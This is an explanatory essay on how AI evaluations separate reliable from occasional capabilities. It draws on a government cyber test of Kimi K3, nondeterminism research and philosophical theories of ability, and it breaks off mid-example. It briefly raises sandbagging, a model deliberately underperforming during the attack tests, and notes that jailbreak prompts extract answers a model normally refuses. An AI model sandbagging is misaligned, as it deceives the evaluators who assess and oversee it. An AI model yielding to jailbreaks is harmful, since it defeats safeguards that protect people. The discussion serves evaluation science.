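# Distinguishing reliable from occasional capabilities in AI evaluations

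## One successful run and a standing ability

In an AI evaluation, evaluators give a model a set of tasks and record which ones it completes. They use the results to judge what the model can do. This is easy when the model always completes a task or never does. But a model often completes a task on one attempt and fails it on the next, and then it is unclear whether the model has the ability, or in what sense.

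In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their tests included The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The evaluators took the single success to indicate that the model "is capable of" attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

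The success may have been luck. A model with only a 3 percent chance of finishing would finish at least once in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. Alternatively, Kimi K3 might be able to finish nearly every time if asked in the right way, and the evaluators' set-up brought that ability out only once. Even dependable success on The Last Ones might not carry over to a real network. NIST points out that the simulation had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack path that its builders had put there on purpose.

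### Why runs of the same task differ

A run is one complete attempt by a model at one task, from the prompt to the final result. Training gives a model a policy, which is a rule that sets the probability of each next output in each context. For a language model, the outputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the context is all the text so far. Software around the model picks one token, adds it to the context, and runs the model again to get the next one.

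Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a small example. A customer-service model has the context "refund order please" and four possible next tokens, each naming an action. The model gives them raw scores z of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting outside the model. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it across more tokens.

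| Next token | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, about six runs in ten would begin by looking up the order and two in ten by escalating the case. In a chat, a different token may change only the wording. The difference matters more in an agent, where software runs the model in a loop, carrying out its outputs as actions and feeding the results back to it. Runs that look up the order have its status in context from then on, unlike runs that escalate.

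Evaluators can try to remove this variation by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token, but identical prompts may still produce different texts. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a 2025 experiment in which 1,000 completions of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman, all at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. The completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

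Completions vary because computers round numbers as they add them, so a total depends slightly on the order of addition. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. The same request therefore gets slightly different token scores depending on how busy the server is, and when two tokens nearly tie, the model can choose a different one. When Thinking Machines used software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test, the faster of two such versions took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

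Hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and found that temperature-zero outputs differed between them, though much less when the calculations used more digits. How often any of this changes a given text is less clear. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) checked a single prompt and found that the output changed from token 58 onward in a batch of eight but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), numerical variation hardly moves token probabilities near 0 or 1 but has a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8, so the problem arises mostly where the probability was already divided among several tokens.

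A small difference between runs can decide whether an agent succeeds. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 real software issues. On one task involving Django, a toolkit for building websites, two runs at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked inside a single file, later inserted its code in the wrong place, and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully, and succeeded. Across the study, temperature zero made runs diverge later (for one agent, the median moved from token 5 to token 56) but did not make the agents' scores more consistent.

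Tools and surroundings also make results vary. Web pages change between runs and databases time out, and fixing the sampler's random seed prevents neither, as Hydari and Iqbal note. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) considers two further sources of variation, ambiguous instructions and plans that differ from run to run. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

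Average scores hide much of the variation between runs on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) put one mid-range model through 32 coding scenarios five times. The overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point on a 100-point scale, yet the model passed only 15 scenarios every time. It failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five repeats but only 12 of them all five times, and a single run could not have identified those 12.

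### Capability, propensity and elicitation

A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do when nothing pushes it either way. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines the terms similarly. The two are easy to confuse because either can cause a failure. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that prefers red and must pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, the same preference doesn't cause an error. The model can compare the two sums equally well in both cases.

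An evaluator observes performance, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates from competence, the possession of the capability. Performance also depends on what surrounds the model. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the bare function that scores next tokens. They treat everything else an evaluator can vary, such as the prompt, the sampling settings and the tools, as background conditions. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, but it makes clear that the one-in-ten figure describes Kimi K3 under particular conditions, including a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

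Elicitation is prompting, tooling or training meant to bring out a model's best performance. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several responses, and having copies of the model criticise one another. Elicitation can improve performance about as much as using five to twenty times the computing power in training.

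A model has an occasional capability if it succeeds in some runs but nobody knows how to make it succeed in nearly every run. It has a reliable capability if it succeeds in nearly every run of a stated kind when someone asks it to. The first definition depends on what people know, so an occasional capability can become reliable when somebody finds a better prompt, even if the model hasn't changed. It is harder to say whether a success that is partly due to luck shows an ability in the ordinary sense, and philosophers have no agreed account of "able to" even for people.

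### The buyer and the safety evaluator

A buyer wants to know whether the model will do the job every time, though the acceptable failure rate depends on the job. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, since a person reviews its work, but unacceptable where nobody does. They ran 15 models, released over about two years, five times on each task. Over that period, accuracy rose quickly but reliability improved only a little, and agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently.

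A company that wanted an agent to test its network's defences would rule out Kimi K3, because it succeeded in only one attempt out of ten. The strongest models that the two institutes had tested before completed The Last Ones in six and seven attempts out of ten, but even they would leave the company with several unfinished jobs.

A safety evaluator asks whether the model could do something dangerous at all. UK AISI makes it a priority not to underestimate the model, because a skilled attacker may find abilities that a casual test missed. The European Union's code of practice on AI takes a similar approach. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use elicitation that is at least as good as the state of the art and matches what likely misusers could manage.

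Nine failures do little to reassure the safety evaluator, because an attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one to work, and better elicitation might raise the success rate. The risk also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. On a network with real defenders, the first failure could set off an alarm and end the attack, and The Last Ones does not model this. The safety evaluator still can't dismiss the successes, though they are too few for the buyer to depend on.

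Testing whether a model can ever do a task and testing whether it can do it reliably require different treatment of the same runs. Keeping the best of ten attempts is a fair way to look for a dangerous capability, but it overstates the reliability of a product whose customers will get one attempt. Two common statistics capture this difference. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do.

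### What the inference assumes

The buyer and the safety evaluator both draw conclusions that go beyond the ten recorded attempts, and they normally assume that runs are independent, with the same chance of success each time. If Kimi K3's chance is one in ten and its runs are independent, ten more attempts will include at least one success about 65 percent of the time. That estimate is unreliable if the success depended on something that changed between attempts, such as an update to the hosting service. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports that an agent gave varying results on 25 percent of 87 tasks in one campaign. In a second campaign, which used 50 of those tasks and the same configuration, results varied on 46 percent. The 50 tasks may have been an unusually unstable selection, or something about the agent or its surroundings may have changed.

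Evaluators also assume that the tested cases represent the rest. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes evaluation as sampling a task from a wider population, then sampling an attempt at that task. Ten runs of The Last Ones sample ten attempts but only one task, so they can't show how success varies between networks. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its statistical guidance, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across all similar questions. Models averaged roughly 83 percent on two of the question sets it discusses, one of word problems about tables and one of logical arguments. Compared with results on the logical arguments, results on the table problems varied less between attempts at the same question but more between questions. Adding questions would therefore improve an estimate of accuracy on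 table problems more than adding repeats would.

Extra questions don't help if they are the wrong kind. In an example from Harding and Sharadin, a man can spot forged Yuan dynasty vases. How strongly this shows that he can also spot forged Ming vases depends on how similar the two kinds of vase are.

A less obvious assumption is that a model can choose among the things it sometimes does. A strategy is a way of doing a task that an observer can describe and recognise in the record of a run. In the Django case, the strategy of searching the whole directory appeared in one of the two runs, but this doesn't show that the model would follow it on request. A policy can give a strategy some probability in a context even if no instruction would raise that probability to near certainty.

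Failures count against a capability only if the model was trying to succeed. Models refuse some requests, so for their comparison, UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with safeguards off. A model could also underperform on purpose without refusing, which researchers call sandbagging. According to NIST, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusal probably doesn't explain the nine unfinished runs. But the model could have attempted the attacks without making a full effort.

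## What "able to" means when success can be luck

*Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness* (Kikkert, 2022) distinguishes two senses of "able to". Suppose a novice happens to solve a Rubik's cube while blindfolded and balancing on one leg. In one sense, the novice was able to do it. Kikkert, following the philosopher Alfred Mele, calls this a simple ability, for which one success is enough. But when people say that somebody can read Urdu or play the saxophone, they mean that the person can do so reliably, which is a robust ability.

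English uses words such as "able to" for both reliable and occasional success. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities*, J. L. Austin remarked that, in ordinary English, a golfer who sinks a difficult putt had the ability to sink it simply because he did. Yet people also hesitate to credit a poor golfer with an ability after one lucky shot. A theory of ability has to account for both reactions.

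### Kenny's two objections

The simplest theory of ability is that a person can do something if it is possible that she does it. Logicians analyse possibility in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. On this theory, she can do A if she does A in at least one relevant, or "accessible", world. In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2024) explains that the accessible worlds are usually taken to be those that match the person's actual make-up and circumstances. A penguin can't fly because it flies in none of these worlds, whereas a swallow can if nothing is stopping it, because it flies in some of them.

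Modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, writes "possibly A" as ◊A. In 1975, the philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that possibility obeys two laws that ability breaks. One is the law that logicians call T:

A → ◊A

Kenny argues that people sometimes do things they lack the ability to do. If he is right, ability is not a kind of possibility, since whatever happens is possible. His example is a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. Kenny says the player lacked the ability to hit it, since he could not repeat the feat. Mandelkern quotes another example, in which Kenny never knows whether "seize" is an exception to the rule "i before e", so he guesses and is right half the time. Kenny denies that he can spell the word, even when he spells it correctly.

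A defender of the possibility theory can reply by dropping the assumption that the actual world always counts as accessible, which T requires. Suppose the accessible worlds are only those in which the darts player throws as badly as usual. The world of his lucky throw is then not accessible, so the theory no longer implies that he has the ability. The result is the weaker modal logic K, which does not include T.

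The reply fails against Kenny's other objection, which concerns this law:

◊(A ∨ B) → (◊A ∨ ◊B)

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the law is that if "A or B" is possible, then A is possible or B is possible. Kenny's example is an ordinary pack of cards, from which someone draws without seeing the faces. The argument runs as follows:

1. She can draw a card that is red or black, because every card is one or the other.
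2. She can't draw a red card on request.
3. She can't draw a black card on request.
4. If ability obeyed the law, anyone able to draw a card that is red or black would be able to draw a red one or able to draw a black one.
5. So ability does not obey the law.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, logicians can prove this law even in K. Suppose she draws a red or black card in some accessible world. If that card is red, there is an accessible world in which she draws a red card, and if it is black, there is one in which she draws a black card. The proof works whichever worlds are accessible, so choosing different ones doesn't avoid the law. Kenny concluded that ability is not a kind of possibility at all.

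### Some action, all outcomes

The logician Mark Brown replied in 1988 that Kenny had refuted only theories on which success in a single world is enough. Brown required success in every world of a set, where the set contains all the outcomes that an action might have. John Horty and Nuel Belnap developed a similar theory in 1995, as part of a logic of what it takes for somebody to see to it that something happens. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, treats both theories as equivalent to one formula. In simplified notation, it is:

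S can do A ⇔ ∃a ∀o: S does A in o

Here a is an action open to S, and o is an outcome of a. ∃ means "there is at least one", and ∀ means "for every". So S can do A if, for at least one action open to S, S does A in every outcome of that action.

The formula gives Kenny's verdict on the darts player. One outcome of his throw is a bullseye, but others are misses, and nothing else he could do would guarantee a bullseye. He may therefore hit it without having been able to, which breaks T. The formula also gives Kenny's verdict on the cards, if the only action open to the person is to draw a card without looking:

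| Result of drawing a card | Happens in some outcome | Happens in every outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The card is red or black | Yes | Yes |
| The card is red | Yes | No |
| The card is black | Yes | No |

The order of "some" and "every" matters. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) describes a grid of 100 buttons, one of which wins a prize. Lizzie may press one button but doesn't know which one wins. For every possible winning button, there is some button she could press to win (∀ before ∃), but no single button wins in every case (∃ before ∀). Brown's formula puts "some action" first, so under it, Lizzie is able to win only if a single choice would work in every case.

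Whether Lizzie can win also depends on what counts as a possible outcome. A bystander who knows that the seventh button is the winner could truly say that she can win, because if the actual wiring is held fixed, every outcome of pushing that button is a win. Someone who considers only what Lizzie knows has to allow for all 100 possibilities. Similarly, once somebody has shuffled the pack of cards, taking the fourth card from the top may be certain to produce a red one. Kenny's words "on request" suggest that he had in mind something a person can do deliberately, and logics of strategy and knowing how include that requirement.

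A more serious difficulty for Brown's theory is that able people sometimes fail. A good golfer may miss an easy putt. If every stroke available to him could miss, the formula implies that he can't make the putt, although most people would say that he can. Hardly any human action is guaranteed to succeed, so the theory implies that people lack many of the abilities they ordinarily take themselves to have.

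Mandelkern and colleagues also object to how Brown's formula handles the phrase "cannot but". If Ginger cannot but eat another cookie, she is not able to refrain from eating one. On Brown's formula, this means that every action open to her has at least one outcome in which she eats another cookie. That would be true even if she only might eat one whatever she did, but the phrase means that she will. Brown accepted this consequence, but Mandelkern and colleagues find it implausible.

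### General and specific ability

Another response to the darts player is that "can" has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two trained tennis players. One stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball, and has the specific ability to serve. The other, miles from any court and without a racquet, lacks the specific ability but keeps the general ability to serve, which comes from training and practice. General abilities also survive temporary obstacles. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) points out that people don't lose the ability to do a handstand whenever they are drunk or on a shaky boat.

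In 1964, the legal philosopher Tony Honoré suggested that success shows a specific ability but not a general one. This would explain the mixed reactions to Austin's golfer, who was able to sink that putt at that moment but may not be able to sink such putts in general. The distinction doesn't rescue the possibility theory, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the theory was meant to cover general abilities too, which a single success does not establish.

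Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, argues that philosophers have conflated two contrasts under these names. One concerns opportunity, as when Mele wrote that he was able to golf, though not just then, because he was in his office, which was too small for a golf course. Kittle calls an ability general if a person can have it without an opportunity to use it, and particular if it includes the opportunity. A person can also have the opportunity alone. For example, a British citizen is able to apply for a British passport even if she could not fill in the forms correctly.

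The other contrast concerns the range of circumstances in which the ability works. Kittle imagines four people who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards. Marvin can do it only while listening to one particular song, Mary only to heavy metal, Marty only to classical music, and Margot to any music at all. None of them can do it in silence. Their abilities clearly differ, yet all four might be sitting in a silent room with no opportunity to use them, so the difference can't lie in opportunity. Kittle calls Margot's ability more generic and Marvin's more specific. ("Specific" here refers to a narrow range, whereas the tennis player's specific ability is what Kittle calls particular.)

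Whether someone has the opportunity to use an ability is independent of how many circumstances the ability works in. Marvin's ability works in very few circumstances, but he has the opportunity to use it if his song is playing and he has a pack of cards in front of him. Margot has no opportunity to use hers in a silent room, even though it works in many circumstances. Kikkert applies the point to surgeons. One surgeon may have a higher success rate at an operation overall, while another has a higher rate with one type of patient, so each is more able in one sense. A single success shows that the person had an opportunity on that occasion, but it shows little about how wide a range of circumstances the ability works in.

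### Success in enough situations

The theories so far have required success in one world or in every outcome, and neither amount seems right. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, proposes something in between, called the success view. Take all the relevant possible situations in which an agent intends to do A. She has the ability to do A if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of them. Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate:

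v = P / I

I is the size of the set of relevant situations in which an agent intends to do A, and P is the size of the subset in which she succeeds. Jaster uses situations rather than whole worlds because one world can contain many attempts.

The modal success rate differs from a track record, which is the proportion of actual attempts that succeeded. A novice who hits the bullseye with his only dart has a perfect track record but a low modal success rate, because most of the throws he might have made would have missed. A track record is evidence about the modal success rate, but on Jaster's view only the modal success rate determines whether someone has the ability.

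The success view accounts for Kenny's cases without requiring success every time. The hopeless darts player hits the bullseye in too few of the situations in which he intends to, while the good golfer sinks the easy putt in enough of them, despite some misses. Someone drawing from the pack gets a red card in about half of the situations in which she intends to, and a card that is red or black in all of the situations in which she intends that. If half is not enough, she can draw a card that is red or black but can't draw a red one, as Kenny held. The proportion that is enough depends on the context, and Jaster sets no fixed threshold.

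Jaster counts only situations in which the person intends to act, so the view partly resembles an older analysis, that an able person would succeed if she tried. It also handles people who could not form the intention. A brainwashed cult member never intends to leave in any situation in which she is still brainwashed, so I is zero and the ratio is undefined. On this view, she lacks the ability to leave.

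General and specific abilities differ in which situations are relevant. Suppose Fred is good at handstands but has broken his arm. To assess his general ability, Jaster keeps Fred's muscles and sense of balance fixed but lets the state of his arm vary, and Fred succeeds in enough situations. To assess his specific ability, Jaster also keeps the broken arm fixed, and Fred fails. At the extreme, an assessor could fix every fact of the actual situation, including those that determine the result, which would leave one relevant situation and a success rate of either 0 or 1. Somebody who jumps a fence by a fluke therefore had the ability to jump it at that moment, even if she could never do so again. Jaster calls this a particular ability, and Mele calls it a simple ability. Here it is measured by success rate, just as a robust ability is.

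Abilities also come in degrees. Jaster separates reliability, which is how often a person succeeds, from achievement, which is how well she performs. A toy model combines them:

SR = (m × R) + (n × A)

SR is the overall success rate, R is the proportion of relevant situations in which the person does the thing at all, and A is the average quality of her performance, with a failure counting as 0 and an ideal performance as 1. The weights m and n depend on what matters in the context.

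Suppose one pianist gets through a piece in nine situations out of ten, with a quality of 0.5 each time, and another gets through it in only six but plays it perfectly in those. Their values of R are 0.9 and 0.6, and their values of A are 0.45 and 0.6. If both weights are 0.5, the first pianist scores higher, 0.675 to 0.6. If the weight on R (m) is 0.25 and the weight on A (n) is 0.75, the second scores higher, 0.6 to about 0.56. An average isn't always the right measure of achievement, because a pianist's best performance may matter most, while an emergency doctor's worst results may matter more than her best.

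### Local control and global availability

A high success rate can still be luck. Anyone who rolls a fair die and hopes for a number lower than six will get one about 83 percent of the time. If an 80 percent success rate is enough for an ability, the success view implies that everyone has the ability to roll a number lower than six. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a die with more sides gives better odds of rolling below its highest number. Kikkert holds that a lucky success isn't the exercise of an ability, however good the odds, and that exercising an ability requires something other than a high proportion of successes.

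The argument draws on the theory of knowledge. Many philosophers think that a person knows something only if her belief could not easily have been false, which they test by asking whether it is true in nearby worlds. Timothy Williamson objected to requiring truth in only most of those worlds, because small risks of error can add up. Kikkert applies this objection to a translator who exercises her ability on each sentence of a text. If exercising an ability allows a small risk of failure, she could exercise hers on every sentence and still be very likely to make a mistake somewhere in the text. If she happened to get the whole text right, her success would be too lucky to count as the exercise of an ability.

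Requiring success in all nearby scenarios would solve the problem but be too strict, so Kikkert requires it only in the very nearest ones, where circumstances differ slightly from the actual ones. This allows abilities to combine. If the translator gets each sentence right in every one of the nearest scenarios, she gets the whole text right in all of them. Getting each sentence right in a high proportion of scenarios doesn't guarantee a high proportion for the whole text, because the errors may fall in different scenarios.

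Kikkert calls this kind of robustness local control and distinguishes it from global availability, which is the range of circumstances in which the act is open to the person. Combining them gives four kinds of ability claim. In the symbols below, ◊ means something is open to the person, R means her success is under her local control, and Gen means "generally".

| Claim | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
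| ◊A | A is open to her | Rolling a six with a fair die |
| ◊RA | Doing A with local control is open to her | A learner driver parking in one particular space |
| Gen◊A | A is open to her in a wide range of circumstances | Rolling a number lower than six |
| Gen◊RA | Doing A with local control is open to her in a wide range of circumstances | An experienced driver parking |

The learner driver has local control when she parks, because she would still have succeeded if the circumstances had been slightly different. But parking is not very available to her globally, because she could not park in many other places or conditions. Conversely, rolling lower than six on a die is available to nearly everyone nearly all the time, but nobody ever has local control over it. A person has more local control the further her situation is from the nearest one in which she would fail.

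The framework offers an answer to the objection that able people sometimes fail. A golfer who misses an easy putt may still generally have the option of sinking putts with control. When he does sink one, Kikkert requires only that he would have succeeded in the nearest scenarios, while Brown's formula requires success in every outcome of the stroke. Kikkert's condition is still strict. If a slightly different breeze would have made the golfer miss, it may be unclear whether his successful putt was an exercise of his ability, because that depends on which scenarios count as nearest.

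A case that other philosophers use against this kind of theory raises the same difficulty. Artemis, a superb archer, shoots at a target and hits it. Unknown to her, Apollo has bewitched all the other practice targets so that force fields protect them. She could easily have aimed at one of those and missed, yet her hit seems clearly skilful. Kikkert replies that the nearest scenarios are those at least as normal as the actual one for the task in question. If the task is hitting targets, these scenarios have ordinary targets and Artemis succeeds in them, but if it is hitting targets in bewitched surroundings, they include the protected targets and her success was luck. The reply is consistent, but it makes the same shot skill or luck depending on how the task is described. Judging local control therefore requires first deciding what the task is and which conditions are normal for it.

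### The case that success shows ability

Many philosophers accept Kenny's judgement that the lucky darts player was not able to hit the bullseye, but others reject it. Boylan (2022), in *Does success entail ability?*, describes someone dashing into the sea with a surfboard as a huge wave rises. An onlooker doesn't know whether the person is a world-class surfer or a fool. If the surfer rides the wave to the shore, the onlooker will find it hard to deny that the surfer was able to ride it.

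Boylan's earlier paper gives two reasons for thinking that success entails ability. First, a terrible darts player who has just hit the bullseye can argue, "I hit the bullseye on that throw, so I was able to hit it on that throw," and the argument seems compelling. Second, it sounds incoherent to say, "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will." If "can't" implies "won't", then "will" implies "can", which is the principle that Kenny denied.

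Mandelkern also argues from probability. In his example, Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws, is about to throw a dart. If ability required control, the chance that she will be able to hit the bullseye would be zero, because she certainly lacks control over where her darts land. Mandelkern claims, from his own intuitions and some informal polling, that most people would instead put the chance at 0.1 percent.

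People might be confusing the chance that Susie is able to hit the bullseye with the chance that she will hit it. Mandelkern tests this with cases where the two differ. If there is a 50 percent chance that Susie throws, the chance that she will hit the bullseye falls to 0.05 percent, but the chance that she can hit it still seems to be 0.1 percent. In another case, a basketball player, Ginger, makes 10 percent of her free throws and has a 20 percent chance of coming on to take one. The chance that she will make the shot is 2 percent, but the chance that she can make it is 10 percent.

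In all these cases, the chance that somebody is able to do something is at least as high as the chance that she tries and succeeds. This is what one would expect if trying and succeeding entailed being able, because a claim is at least as probable as any claim that entails it. Mandelkern also explains Kenny's cards. Somebody about to draw from the pack has a 50 percent chance of being able to draw a red card and a 50 percent chance of being able to draw a black one. Neither "she can draw a red card" nor "she can draw a black card" is probable enough to assert, but that doesn't make them both false.

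Boylan nevertheless thinks that the principle that success entails ability fails while the result is still open. Suppose a fairly bad darts player always hits the board but has little control over where, and the board is divided into a million numbered regions. The player knows that the next dart will hit one of them. If success entails ability, then there is a particular region that the player can hit on this throw. Before the throw, it would not be credible for the player to claim this. Mandelkern's treatment of the cards suggests the reply that there is such a region, but nobody knows which one it is. The two positions differ largely over whether that reply is acceptable or absurd.

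Boylan's own solution compares claims about ability with claims about the future. Suppose a ruler will toss a coin tonight to decide whether to fight a sea battle tomorrow. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, a prediction that there will be a battle is neither true nor false today. Yet if the battle happens, people will say the prediction was right. Similarly, before the dart leaves the player's hand, no action open to the player settles where it will land, so it is neither true nor false that the player can hit region 1. If the dart lands there, it becomes true, but only in retrospect, that the player was able to hit it.

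Mandelkern and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. In their account, a person can do A if there is some practically available action such that she would do A if she tried that action. Before a throw, the available actions are usually those she could reasonably choose as a way of doing A, given what she knows. For Susie, aiming at the bullseye is one of these, but it isn't settled that she would hit it if she aimed. After a throw, the action she performed almost always counts as available too, so if it led to a bullseye, she was able to hit one. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, object that accounts of this kind take for granted the ability to perform basic actions. Mandelkern and colleagues concede that availability may depend partly on a person's abilities, and say they aim to clarify ability claims, not to define them in other terms.

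The dispute is about specific abilities, which concern one action at one time. According to Mandelkern, everyone will agree that doing something once doesn't show a general ability to do it. If Susie hits the bullseye at 3 pm, Mandelkern would say she was able to hit it then, and Kenny would say she wasn't. Both could agree that her chance of hitting it with the next dart is still about one in a thousand.

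## Reliable success when the model tries

Most theories of ability are about people, who have intentions and act on them. Harding and Sharadin adapt these theories to machine learning models. Roughly, they propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* cites this as a philosophical definition of an AI system's capabilities. The definition needs an account of what "reliably" and "tried" mean for a model, which Harding and Sharadin work towards by asking what is wrong with a much simpler test.

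### Lucky answers and bad conditions

An evaluator first has to turn a task into queries, which are individual test cases with a rule for what counts as success. If the task is adding two-digit numbers, one query might be the pair 23 and 34, and success would be the output 57. In the simplest test, the evaluator runs one query under one set of background conditions and concludes that the model has the capability if the answer is right and lacks it if the answer is wrong.

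Harding and Sharadin's first requirement for a better test is that the model succeed reliably. They imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token uniformly at random. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM has a one in 100,000 chance of producing any particular one-token answer and a one in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing any particular ten-token answer. Because the chance is never zero, UNIFORM could pass the simple test on any query, although it can do almost nothing. An evaluator therefore has to look for success across a range of queries, and the more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the capability.

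Harding and Sharadin's second demand is that the test separate competence from performance, a distinction familiar from the linguist Noam Chomsky's work. In their example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may make mistakes when he is distracted or the light is poor, but he still has the competence. Language models' performance also depends on conditions. Scores rise when the prompt includes worked examples, and "jailbreak" prompts can get answers to requests that a model normally refuses. On one set of abstract puzzles, performance improved when researchers changed how the software split text into tokens. Harding and Sharadin think these changes affect how well evaluators bring out a capability but don't change the capability itself.

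Both demands lead to what Harding and Sharadin take to be the definition that most practitioners already use:

M can do X ⇔ ∃B: M reliably succeeds at X across queries in B

M is the model and B is a set of background conditions. UNIFORM fails because it isn't reliable under any conditions. A model that does badly with one prompt can still have the capability, as long as it does well with another.

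### Right answers for the wrong reason

The ordinary definition still counts some successes that it shouldn't. Suppose Kevin correctly sorts every vase in a large test. He may have already memorised which ones were forged, or he may be separating worn vases from well-kept ones in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. In either case he is reliable on this test, but his score gives no reason to trust him with a new vase. The third demand, non-coincidence, excludes such successes as evidence of the capability.

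Language models have passed tests both by memorising material and by using shortcuts. GPT-4 had largely memorised a set of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers used to test causal reasoning. An earlier model, BERT, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but it relied heavily on shortcuts, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. A model using that shortcut would accept that "the judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer thanked the judge". BERT did worse on examples that researchers wrote to make the shortcuts fail.

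A system can score higher than another and still be less able to handle new cases. Chen, Grimm and colleagues compare two imaginary systems in *Machine understanding* that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of past measurements and gets 83 percent of a test right. EQUATION uses the formula d = ½gt² and gets 76 percent right, because the formula ignores air resistance. Only EQUATION can answer a question about a time that isn't in the table. Which system is better depends on whether anyone will ask about such times.

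### Would succeed if it tried

To exclude coincidental successes, Harding and Sharadin borrow from the conditional analysis of ability, which Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, traces back at least to the philosopher G. E. Moore. In its basic form, it is:

S can do A ⇔ S would do A if S tried to do A

There are two classic objections. Austin's is that able people sometimes fail. If a gust of wind carries a good golfer's putt off course, it is false that he would have succeeded if he tried, since he did try and missed. Keith Lehrer's is that people can be unable to do something they would do if they chose to. He imagined being offered a bowl of sweets that included some red ones, to which he had a pathological aversion. He would have taken a red one if he had chosen to, but his aversion prevented him from choosing to, so he was unable to take one. Similarly, a comatose patient who would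 move an arm if she tried is unable to move it because she can't try.

Some philosophers reply that an ability is a disposition, like fragility. A glass stuffed with protective packing is still fragile, although it would not break if struck, and the golfer keeps his ability in the wind. Lehrer's cases resemble a dead wire that would become live as soon as a conductor touched it. The wire would conduct if touched, but until then it has no disposition to conduct. Vetter objects that people often exercise abilities without trying to. They scratch their noses while thinking about something else, and cyclists make small balancing movements without deciding to.

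Harding and Sharadin add a condition about trying to the ordinary definition:

M can do X ⇔ ∃B: across queries in B, it reliably holds that if M tries to do X, M succeeds

The condition needs to hold only reliably, so an occasional gust of wind doesn't matter. Vetter's objection also has less force here, because Harding and Sharadin use "try" in a very thin sense: a model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. This doesn't require a will or an intention, and they say that nothing depends on whether it counts as "trying". Lehrer's objection is harder to answer, because a developer might train a model never to try to do something.

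### A behavioural test for trying

A good explanation of an output should predict what the model would have produced if the input had been different. Harding and Sharadin turn this into a test with two conditions. The output must change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant.

In one example, a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" in three situations. In the first, the prompt contains only the question, and in the other two, an instruction comes before the question.

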